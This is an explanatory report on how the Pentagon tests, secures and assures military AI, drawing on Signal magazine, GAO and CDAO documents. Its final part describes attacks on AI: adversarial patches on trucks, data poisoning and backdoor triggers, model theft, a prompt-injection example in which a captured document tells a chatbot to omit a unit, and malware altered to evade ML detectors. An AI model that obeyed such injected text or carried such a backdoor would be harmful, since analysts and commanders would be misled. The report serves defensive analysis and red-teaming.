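# Signal magazine's reporting on how the Pentagon tests, secures and trusts AI

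## What is Signal, and how does the Pentagon test AI?

Signal is the magazine and news site of AFCEA International, a US membership association for people in the military, government and industry who work on communications, cyber and intelligence technology. Both date from 1946, when military and industry leaders wanted to keep the ties they had formed during the Second World War. The association began as the Armed Forces Communications Association, added "Electronics" to its name in 1954 and now has more than 140 chapters, according to AFCEA's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026). Signal originally covered the Army Signal Corps, the branch that runs the Army's communications. Its reporters now cover AI too, and their articles show how officials, researchers and vendors explain the testing and protection of military AI to one another.

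An in-house staff in Fairfax, Virginia, writes and edits the magazine, which AFCEA's members receive at no extra cost. AFCEA's *About SIGNAL* describes the readers as senior leaders, managers, technical experts and the companies that support them. Signal's reporters gather some of the material at conferences and in interviews. Around TechNet Cyber, an AFCEA conference in Baltimore in June 2026, they recorded podcasts with the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and with Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs its information systems agency. Experts from government, industry and universities also write signed pieces, some of them for an annual writing award sponsored by the contractor ManTech. Companies can also pay for space. AFCEA's *TechNet Cyber 2026 Coverage* (2026) included links to Signal's reporting and a labeled sponsor's article from a firm that helps contractors write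 bids.

AFCEA therefore owns the publication and also organizes many of the events that its reporters cover. When the pandemic stopped the conferences, Signal's webinars added "significantly to AFCEA's coffers", according to the anniversary article. Cyndy Hogan, who edits all of Signal's web and print content, also handles executive communications for the association, according to AFCEA's staff page. AFCEA calls the reporting unbiased, and these ties do not prove otherwise. But an official who speaks at a TechNet conference is a guest of Signal's owner, and an article about the speech is better evidence of what the official said than of whether it is true. Checking whether it is true requires other documents, above all the Pentagon's own guidance on testing.

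### Why software that learns is harder to test

Test and evaluation means measuring what a system does, then judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. The Pentagon divides this work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing runs alongside design and engineering. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the Department of the Air Force, says this testing covers components, subsystems and the joining of hardware to software, and checks whether the product meets its technical specifications and contract. Operational testing is closer to real use. For an aircraft, developmental testers focus mainly on safe flight and operational testers on tactics. A separate Pentagon office oversees operational testing, and in December 2024 it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, with procedures specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous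 systems.

Assurance is broader than testing. It is the argument and evidence that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. A test may show that a drone found 90 of the 100 trucks in a set of images. Someone still has to argue that those trucks resemble the ones the drone will encounter and that missing ten in a hundred is tolerable.

Older testing methods are enough for some AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats "procedural" AI, in which programmers write the rules, as "just software" from a tester's point of view. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Few of them have a plain meaning, so a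 tester cannot tell from reading them what the model will do in an untested case.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. It was written by staff of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, with co-authors from the research organizations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper contrasts learned models with deterministic software on the ground that nobody can test a learned model exhaustively. But nobody exhaustively tests a program that takes two 64-bit numbers either, since it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. The guidebook explains the difference better, in terms of how far a tester can generalize from the results. If a written rule sounds an alarm above 80 degrees, checks on either side of 80 reveal a good deal about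 every other temperature. With a learned model, a small change in the input can flip the output, so success on a thousand images is a weaker reason to expect success on the next one.

Data is a second difficulty because it limits both the model and the test. A model trained only on summer images of trucks may fail in snow, and testers will not find out if their images come from the same summer. Collecting images of every rare situation may cost more than any program can afford. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a passenger jet landing on a highway. People expect a self-driving car to avoid the jet, but hardly any training set shows this situation.

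A test result also does not stay valid for long. As sensors wear out and the surroundings change, the data a model receives becomes less like the data it learned from, which engineers call drift. Developers also retrain models, and a retrained model is in effect a new one. Opponents, meanwhile, craft inputs to fool the model.

### Four frameworks and one drone

The CDAO took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 as its first central AI office. By July 2022 the new office had a team for testing and responsible AI. Jane Pinelis, its chief of AI assurance, described the aim in CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) as "justified confidence", and noted that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance and different evidence. The fact sheet acknowledges that testing all operating conditions is impossible,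 so it calls for continued monitoring of systems as they evolve. Jon Elliott, who led test and evaluation at the office, was already telling DefenseScoop that finding enough qualified people would be hard.

The team then wrote down what testers should look at. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from February, outlines the office's plans to explain existing techniques, develop new ones, supply code and guides for common tasks, and turn good practice into policy. In May, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks, each for a different level of testing. A drone that detects vehicles can illustrate all four.

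To test **the trained model**, testers check whether its data are sound, whether its errors fall unevenly, how well it copes with disturbance, and whether anyone will notice drift. For the drone, they would run the detector on labeled images not used to train it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a vehicle, and the detector finds 90 of them but raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 empty images, or 495. It classifies about 95% of all images correctly, but only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, point to a vehicle. A single accuracy figure would hide this problem, and so would bad labels. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, warned in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that no AI the department deploys will succeed unless the department gets its "data house in order".

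**Human-systems integration.** This part covers how much the people who work with the AI trust it, how heavy their mental workload is, and whether they can see enough of what the AI is doing to make good decisions. If the drone's operator gets 585 alerts, they may start to dismiss them all, including the 90 that matter. Testers would therefore measure the operator and the detector together, for instance by counting how many real vehicles they report and how long each decision takes.

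**Systems integration.** A good model can still fail if the system around it is faulty, and the test on stored images would not reveal those faults. Testers therefore check the system's functions, reliability, security and compatibility with other equipment. For example, the drone's radio link may compress the video until small vehicles blur, or its onboard computer may process too few frames. The detector may also find the truck, but the software may place it 200 meters away on the commander's map.

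The final stage is **operational testing**, in which users carry out representative missions in a realistic setting against a realistic adversary. Evaluators look at effectiveness, suitability (roughly, whether a unit can keep the system working) and survivability. Soldiers would fly the drone in bad weather over ground where an opposing team has parked trucks under nets, set out decoys and jammed the radio.

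The argument for having all four levels is that each catches failures the one before can miss. The May 2024 announcement doesn't include a common passing grade. It describes the frameworks as a first step, to be followed by guidebooks, "codebooks" and studies of special subjects.

### The two documents of 2025

The Pentagon's office for developmental testing published more detailed guidance in February 2025. Its guidebook includes a section on the CDAO's four frameworks and is based on the premise that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The office recommends four changes in practice.

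Testers should join a project while developers are still building the model, because each round of training changes what there is to test. They should supplement physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a given property. In the drone's case, proving that the aircraft can never leave a set area is far more plausible than proving that it will recognize every truck. Testers should also help write requirements that a practical test program can check, which would rule out "detects vehicles reliably." They should measure whether users' trust matches the system's real performance, and their measurements should shape the plan for how troops will use it. For example, if the detector fails at dusk, the simplest fix may be to order troops not to fly the drone then.

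This first release focuses on the kind of machine learning used in detectors and classifiers. The office left the special problems of testing generative AI, such as chatbots, to later editions, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon kept adopting AI in the meantime. CDAO's *Organization* records the launch of GenAI.mil, a site that offers generative AI tools to all of the department's military, civilian and contract employees.

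The framework by Kapusta and colleagues followed in April 2025 and addresses a different question, that of who has to be convinced and by what. They observe that separate offices each check their own part. A security team may test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board approves its mechanics, and neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve. The separate reviews also waste time because developers rerun tests and rewrite reports for every office. Kapusta and colleagues want one argument that draws on all the evidence. Its top-level claim is that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. Risk here combines the severity and probability of a mishap.

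In the first phase, *prepare*, the developers:

1. open an assurance plan, with aims, resources and a timeline;
2. describe the mission need, such as finding vehicles along a border road;
3. document the system, its users and its limits, including foreseeable misuse;
4. record what is specific to the AI: models, data, dealings with people, and who is accountable;
5. break the top claim into smaller ones, for example that the drone finds a stated share of trucks by day below a stated height;
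6. settle what evidence each claim needs and who will review and accept it;
7. assign the work, with roles and a schedule;
8. write the rules for keeping watch on the system once troops have it.

The second phase, *establish*, is a loop. The team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyzes the results, makes improvements, and checks that they are in place and work. Assessments can be simulations, audits or surveys as well as tests. The evidence goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim is true. Reviewers examine the case, and the designated people either accept it or have the team repeat the loop. The system leaves this phase only when they accept the case for the top claim.

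*Maintain*, the third phase, lasts as long as the system is in use, and its activities can happen in any order. Staff monitor performance and signs of drift, collect operators' complaints, watch for new regulations and review what they have gathered. They control which version of the model each drone carries and tell stakeholders about changes. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after any major change and whenever an unforeseen risk appears. They also deal with incidents and emerging risks, update the plan and carry out its other activities, such as operator training. Retraining the detector on winter images would count as a modification, so the old approval would not automatically apply.

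The scheme is sensible, but it lets developers set the criteria by which others will judge their system. Kapusta and colleagues don't prescribe a level of performance, a limit on risk, a method or a division of roles. This flexibility lets the same process serve a logistics program and an armed drone, but a program in a hurry could also write modest claims and then meet them. The safeguard is that stakeholders must accept the case. By definition, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in it, so much depends on who counts as relevant and how closely they examine the case. Kapusta and colleagues concede that programs will need more detail before they can apply the process, and they leave templates, guides and examples to future work.

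### The CDAO in late 2026

The office behind this work has since moved and changed its name. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put it under the under secretary for research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That gave it the same superior as the office that wrote the guidebook. MeriTalk reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left the CDAO in the months before the move, and that a defense official said its statutory duties would continue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then grouped the CDAO with the department's other innovation bodies under Emil Michael, the same under secretary, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. Jack Shanahan, a former director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence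 Center, liked the rationale but told Breaking Defense that he expected "friction ahead".

In early 2026 the Pentagon still lacked some of the capacity to oversee and test AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In March the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system that could keep testing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as developers released them (Military Times, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

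In April 2026 the CDAO's *AI Assurance* page read only "Coming Soon", which could mean a redesign, a delay or a dropped plan. Its list of leaders for June included a David Jin, the same name as the framework's contact author, as acting deputy for its "enterprise" work. In July its *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered all four frameworks and the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of software tools for testing models. Together, these pages count against the idea that the office had abandoned testing, although a web page can stay online after the team that wrote it has gone.

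On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following an order by President Trump that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change reflects no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations in place. According to the announcement, published in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programs and partnerships will continue "uninterrupted". The announcement describes getting tools to troops "at speed and scale" and names two programs, the Maven Smart System for command and intelligence and the War Data Platform, but doesn't mention testing or assurance. Eleven days later, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website listed only two officials,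 its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons did not give her an updated account of the office's structure, and neither source shows who now runs its testing.

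## Is the Pentagon able to test the AI it is fielding?

On July 15, 2025, four specialists from industry and universities discussed AI testing at TechNet Emergence, an AFCEA conference in Reston, Virginia. Signal's account of the panel, AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, places it on a Tuesday, and the date comes from the conference page, AFCEA's *TechNet Emergence 2025* (2025). The panel met seven weeks after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that oversees operational testing.

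Missy Cummings, a former Navy F/A-18 pilot who directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, spoke with those cuts in mind. She called putting generative AI inside a weapon "the dumbest idea I have ever heard" and said it would kill someone. She wanted it kept out of every safety-critical system, especially if no part of the government could check that the system met its basic requirements. During her time in the Navy, she said, 36 fighter pilots died in three years, all because of problems that testing could have detected. She blamed poor interaction between pilot and aircraft, designers who misunderstood the pilot's workload, and systems that should not have been designed that way.

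Those aircraft had no generative AI, so the deaths are not evidence of how often a language model would fail in a missile. Signal's article doesn't identify the accidents, which makes it hard to judge whether testing would have caught every cause. An independent testing office doesn't guarantee safety. Congress created the Pentagon's in 1983, about when the F/A-18 entered service, so these pilots probably died while the office existed, although some were no doubt flying older designs. The deaths do support the CDAO's advice to test operator and machine together, but Cummings's objection to generative AI in particular needs other evidence. The Pentagon's developmental testing guidebook, then five months old, gives her some support because it had left generative AI to a later edition.

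Jane Pinelis, who previously led AI assurance at the CDAO and now works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said the government should enforce a set of testing policies for AI. She said developers should have their models evaluated early, so that they can fix mistakes before building on them, and then often and in a repeatable way. Repeatability matters because a tester who changes both the test and the model cannot tell which change caused a different score. Pinelis also wanted the Pentagon to store its test data and build "live, virtual and constructive" simulations. Troops use real equipment in live exercises, people operate simulators in virtual ones, and a computer also controls the forces in constructive ones.

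Simulation can mislead, though. In a simulator test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI dogfighter easily beat a human pilot. In a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel maneuvers that had excited its developers. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told this story in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He concluded that operators have to be involved long before operational testing.

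Steven Meier, a technology executive on the TechNet panel, added that none of this works without testers who understand the algorithms. Jennifer Sample, chief technology officer of the contractor Empower AI, said people in the field would have to get "comfortable with this tension" between differing views. Her comment describes the panel fairly, but it doesn't settle who decides when a tester and a program manager disagree.

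### The cuts to operational testing

Hegseth's May 27 order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with at most one senior executive, and ended contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered rapid delivery of the best systems to troops. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

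Counts of the office's staff before the order differ. A defense official told Military Times (2025) that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). But the posts listed by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89. Depending on the starting figure, the office lost between 63% and 76% of its civilian positions. It had regained some by January 2026, when GAO listed 45. The cyber program was back to nine of its ten posts, but land warfare had only five of its 19.

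The armed services have their own test organizations, and this office checks their work for the defense secretary and Congress. Cummings therefore goes too far in describing a government with nobody left to evaluate a weapon. But the Pentagon did lose much of its ability to check the services' testing, including some of the capacity most relevant to AI. The office had issued the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI only five months before the order. The reorganization then eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

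GAO's auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The "action officers" who assess individual programs told the auditors they now had more programs, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. The end of one support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the archive. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository, which is close to what Pinelis had asked for.

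The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which the services use for rapid prototyping and fielding. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain testing requirements.

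Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked in a letter for the analysis behind it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wrote that the Pentagon had supplied no justification as of May and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring him to request enough money for the office to do its job.

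Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He is right that a useful system delivered five years late leaves troops worse off in the meantime. But acquisition risk becomes operational risk when a fault goes unnoticed until combat, so whether the approach lowers operational risk depends on how many serious faults the missing testers would have found. GAO reported a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed cases. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people to document shortfalls will also confirm fewer of them.

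Outsiders have since found this harder to check. The office released its 2025 annual report in March 2026, but by July 31 its website no longer listed any of its annual reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered them moved to a restricted network, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The reporting cited the risk that adversaries would use AI to search them for weaknesses. The concern is plausible, since AI is good at combining scattered details. Even so, the law requires an unclassified version, and the watchdog group POGO found on August 17 that only the links were gone and the files were still on the site, where an adversary could presumably have found them too.

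### The Army's case for testing at speed

Maj. Christopher Nelson of the Army Test and Evaluation Command argued for faster testing at TechNet Augusta, an AFCEA conference in Georgia, in August 2026. Speed can be "an enabler of rigor" if testers start early, integrate often and share their data, he said in AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. He called the idea that speed and rigor are opposed a common misconception. Nelson, a former program manager, remembered testers as people with clipboards who received a finished system, wrote an exhaustive list of its faults and sent it back. A system that failed might then take years to reach soldiers. His command now runs a "continuous evaluation campaign", in which testers work alongside developers and units.

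The system, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to replace separate Army systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. Its four layers are radios and satellite links, computers and cloud storage, a shared data layer, and the applications that commanders use. Signal describes some of this as technology the Army "hasn't owned before". Nelson said the Army had never had a true data layer, so his command had never evaluated one.

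A radio is easier to test than a data layer, because engineers know what a good radio does and can measure its range. A data layer feeds many applications at once. If it mistranslates a vehicle's position, the map, the artillery software and any AI model that uses the position may all be wrong, and each may look faulty when tested alone. AI is hard to test for a different reason. Nelson said that asking a language model how it reached an answer merely confirms the biases of the user and the model. The model's explanation is more generated text, not a record of its calculation. "Evaluating AI is tough," he said, and he invited companies in the audience to suggest better methods.

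Who owns the software also matters, because companies build and update much of it and the Army depends on them for access to its workings. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Lattice, made by the defense company Anduril, as the basis for the common data layer.

Army officials had anticipated part of this problem by May 2023, when they presented Project Linchpin, a pipeline for supplying AI to the Army's sensing, targeting and intelligence systems. Mark Kitz, who ran the responsible program office, admitted in AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence* that the early prototypes had used "very clean data sets", but data from Army sensors would be "very 'dirty'". He expected to need many models, whose performance would vary widely between data sets. Linchpin was supposed to provide a trusted environment where the Army could test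 each model on Army data. Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's vice chief of staff, described the models as disposable and hoped to "rip and replace" them.

Using replaceable models keeps the Army from depending on one vendor, but it also requires more testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for regression testing after any retraining in the field, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether the update broke something. A new model needs at least as much testing. The Army can therefore replace models quickly only if it already has realistic field data and a way to automate the tests.

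Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army would consolidate Linchpin under the next-generation network. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, who by then headed the program office, said that Linchpin would probably be renamed "AI and ML tools". He didn't expect the Army to abandon the capability. The effort that Nelson's command is now evaluating is thus responsible for meeting the need that Linchpin identified.

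### What the tests of the command system found

An early security review of the NGC2 prototype went badly. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, wrote that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". According to the memo, as quoted by the Reuters reporter Stone, the Army could not see what users were doing or "verify that the software itself is secure". Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and its partner Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. The Army said that it had mitigated the problems (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

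Nelson could fairly count this as a success for early checking, since a reviewer found serious flaws while the system was still a prototype. But ExecutiveGov also quoted Chiulli complaining of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". That rush had helped to cause the flaws, although it had also brought the review forward.

Nelson's own command has since written detailed evaluations, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarizes one from an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators reported progress in all four layers, including AI applications, and data sharing with partners. They judged the communications links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". Five months into the monthly exercises, testers had yet to examine how the data layer works with the cloud when connections are poor or an enemy blocks them, conditions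 a capable opponent would try to create. Work also remained on vulnerabilities and data translation.

In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took the system into the Mojave Desert for ten days, against an opposing force. Simulations added messages to imitate the traffic of more units, and more than 100 assessors recorded results, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. In DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), soldiers told a reporter who watched for four days that they liked the real-time tracking and some of the AI applications. They also said that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

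The U.S. Army declared the system ready to spread across the force on July 29, the day the exercise ended. In the Army's announcement, *Army leaders* (2026), Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized." Army leaders had ten months of earlier trials to draw on, but they can't have waited for a full analysis of what those 100 assessors had just collected. They left room to drop weak components, and officials told DefenseScoop that some hardware and redundant applications might go no further.

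This record supports about half of Nelson's claim. Frequent trials exposed faults, soldiers' complaints reached the developers, and GAO judged that the Army's use of feedback generally matched that of leading companies. GAO's two recommendations concerned the fielding schedule and the total cost, not the testing. Rigor is harder to confirm. Neither GAO's summary nor the Army's announcement gives an error rate for any AI application or the minimum performance the Army would have accepted, so the system could have improved throughout the ten trials and still not been good enough.

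The results also may not transfer well, because the division that tested the complete system did so in a desert, and the next recipient, the headquarters of I Corps, focuses on the Pacific. The Hawaii-based 25th Infantry Division tried a rival prototype from Lockheed Martin on older hardware. The Army also keeps adding software. In October 2026 it awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for further applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

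This program is also not typical, because it uses an acquisition route designed for software, whose small teams include testers from the start. As Warren and Norcross noted in their letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for its major and middle-tier programs largely leave out the advice to "involve testers early", which is Nelson's first condition for combining speed with rigor. Those programs account for most spending on weapons.

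### Updates in hours and days

Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when he told an audience at the Center for a New American Security that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI. He said nobody in the world was better at testing than the American services, but their strength was in systems that developers upgraded every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a gradual introduction. He expected AI updates to come within hours or days, especially in a war, when a model without updates would become outdated or be defeated by an enemy's countermeasures.

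The Army's continuous evaluation is a step toward what Shanahan wanted, and by that measure the Pentagon is better prepared than when he spoke. It has not yet shown that it can test at the pace he described. The command system's exercises were mostly monthly, and the outside office that should check the services' work has about half as many civilian posts as before, or fewer. Shanahan also warned that fear of losing to China could lead the Pentagon to do too little testing. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll came close to that reasoning in July 2026, when he said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

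For wartime, Shanahan suggested putting qualified AI testers in units, perhaps with a patch like the one Air Force Weapons School graduates wear, so that updates would not have to go back to a central facility for testing. These testers could catch a bad update before a mission if they already had realistic data and a test that takes minutes. But they might feel pressure to approve an update, because they would work for the commander who wants it that day.

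## How can military AI be attacked, and who can vouch for its parts?

A tester in a combat unit may find that an update fails in dust or over a weak radio link. Tests can estimate how often such accidental failures happen. But an enemy looks for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly, so a low error rate in ordinary conditions offers little protection. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defenses against them.

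The simplest attack changes the model's input rather than the model itself. A crew might fix a printed pattern to a truck so that a drone's detector reports an empty road, although a person looking at the same picture would see the truck. Researchers could manipulate AI through its inputs as early as 2014, according to *SABER*, a DARPA program page.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the material a model learns from. The model may then get worse at everything, or only at recognizing one kind of target. It may also contain a backdoor, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes as a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. For example, a poisoned drone detector might ignore any truck with a certain marking but pass every test that doesn't include the marking. Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data,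 engineering and software, told Breaking Defense that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". That is plausible if it means that every very large collection of text contains some planted text. But that wouldn't mean every such model gives dangerous answers, and Swanson was more concerned about algorithms that inform battlefield decisions.

Attackers can also steal a model, either by breaking into the network that holds it or by imitating its answers. An opponent with a copy of the drone's detector could privately test camouflage against it. A 2020 audit of the Pentagon's AI projects found that Pentagon components and contractors had not fully implemented the required security controls, so intruders could steal information about some of the country's most valuable AI. Morgan Livingston, who works on AI policy, quotes the audit in AFCEA's *Securing Machine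 Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*.

Prompt injection works on language models because they receive their instructions and the material they are processing as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. For example, if an intelligence analyst asks a chatbot to summarize captured documents and one of them contains an instruction to leave out a certain unit, the chatbot may follow it and produce a summary that reads well but omits the unit.

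### From malware to the battlefield

Brian Behe, a data scientist at the security company CyberPoint International, said on a panel at an AFCEA conference in Baltimore that his team had used reinforcement learning to alter malware files without changing what the malware did. The altered files got past detectors built with machine learning. They also beat commercial antivirus software "in a number of instances", Behe said in AFCEA's *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Is Real*, but he gave no success rate. The panel apparently predates the chatbot boom, since another speaker thought interest in AI was waning and predicted "a grand resurgence" in ten years.

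Behe advised developers to add altered malware to their training data. This helps against the tricks in the training set, but attackers can then look for others. Malware is an unusually easy case for attackers because they control every byte of the file and can keep testing new versions in private. The crew with the patterned truck can't control the drone's angle, the light or the dust, and may never learn whether the pattern worked.

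Most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The agency concluded that the security risks of AI in battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In March 2025, it announced a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER, which is meant to build a model red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses.

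Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who managed the program, told Signal that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". In AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said attackers could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links that carry the data. A self-driving supply truck with a sound model may still take the wrong road if someone changes the scene in front of it or interferes with a sensor, and a red team that tests only the model would miss both attacks.

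The flaws found in an early security review of the Army's command system support Bastian's criticism, since they had little to do with any model. But the Pentagon's written guidance was already broader than his criticism suggests, since three of the CDAO's four testing frameworks cover more than the model. The Pentagon still lacked a developed capability to attack a whole fielded system under realistic conditions, and SABER addresses that gap.

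Bastian described four stages over about two years. The first four months are for planning. In the next nine, the teams run four exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, set baseline measures for attackers and defenders, and use the results to improve the red team's methods. They then repeat the work with drones for another nine months. The last two months or so are for winding down and writing up the tactics. Bastian's partners included U.S. Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the operational testing office that Hegseth cut.

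SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the program and take part in field tests. If SABER's 24 months began around then, the ground-vehicle exercises would start in about September 2026 and the drone exercises would end in early 2028. Kitware expects its methods to uncover weaknesses that might otherwise stay hidden until deployment, but DARPA is paying the company to find them, and no results appear to be public yet.

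The schedule also limits how much SABER can help. In 2025 DARPA was focusing on vehicles that the services could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before the red team finishes. The program leaves out chatbots as well. Bastian said companies were already attacking their own language models, but nobody was doing the same to older kinds of machine learning inside military equipment.

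Finding new attacks is also in tension with measuring old ones. In its answers to bidders, DARPA (2025) gave heavy weight to novel and varied attacks and said that repeatability would be "important, too". A single failure proves that a weakness exists, but a commander deciding whether to field the vehicle would also need to know how often the attack works. The agency did promise a reusable toolkit as a key output, which other testers could use to measure that rate.

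### Who pays for the repair?

In a July 2022 article, Livingston argues that security depends on organizations and incentives as well as technical defenses, because somebody has to pay to fix the weaknesses that red teams find. After a poisoning attack, a model's owner must gather and check new data and retrain the model. The expense gives the owner a reason to leave a flawed model in service or to avoid looking closely for flaws. Livingston gives no example of a Pentagon program that did either. Her argument is a prediction from incentives, but a believable one, since companies also delay repairs to ordinary software.

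Her second argument is that sharing data and models creates security risks. The Pentagon wants its components to pool data and reuse models, which saves money and means each program doesn't have to start from scratch. But a central store of data is a valuable target for poisoning, and reusing a compromised model spreads the compromise. For example, a backdoor in one vehicle detector can reach all five programs that build on it.

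The Pentagon has since gone further in that direction. In a January 9, 2026 memo, summarized in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), Hegseth ordered its components to hand over catalogs of their data within 30 days and let the CDAO direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Sharing also has security benefits, because more people may notice a fault and a single repair can reach every user. For that to work, somebody has to know which programs use which data and models.

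Pooled data can also spoil a test. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing requires test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. If both sets come from the same poisoned pool, the model's output will match the test data and both will be wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that a comparison is invalid when the reference data are poisoned too.

### Three executives and their products

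Signal asked technology executives about the supply chain problem in AFCEA's *Securing the Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain May Require an Abundance of AI*. The AI supply chain is the data, models, software, hardware and suppliers from which a system is built. Three of the executives work for companies that sell something relevant to protecting it.

Rob Carey, president of Cloudera Government Solutions, stressed the integrity of data. When he was mobilized for Iraq, somebody asked him what would happen if an intruder changed the blood types in his unit's records. Doctors could have given wounded troops the wrong blood. The example is hypothetical and involves no AI, but it illustrates his point well, because even a perfect algorithm given a false record will recommend the wrong blood. Cloudera sells data software, and the story isn't evidence for any particular data product.

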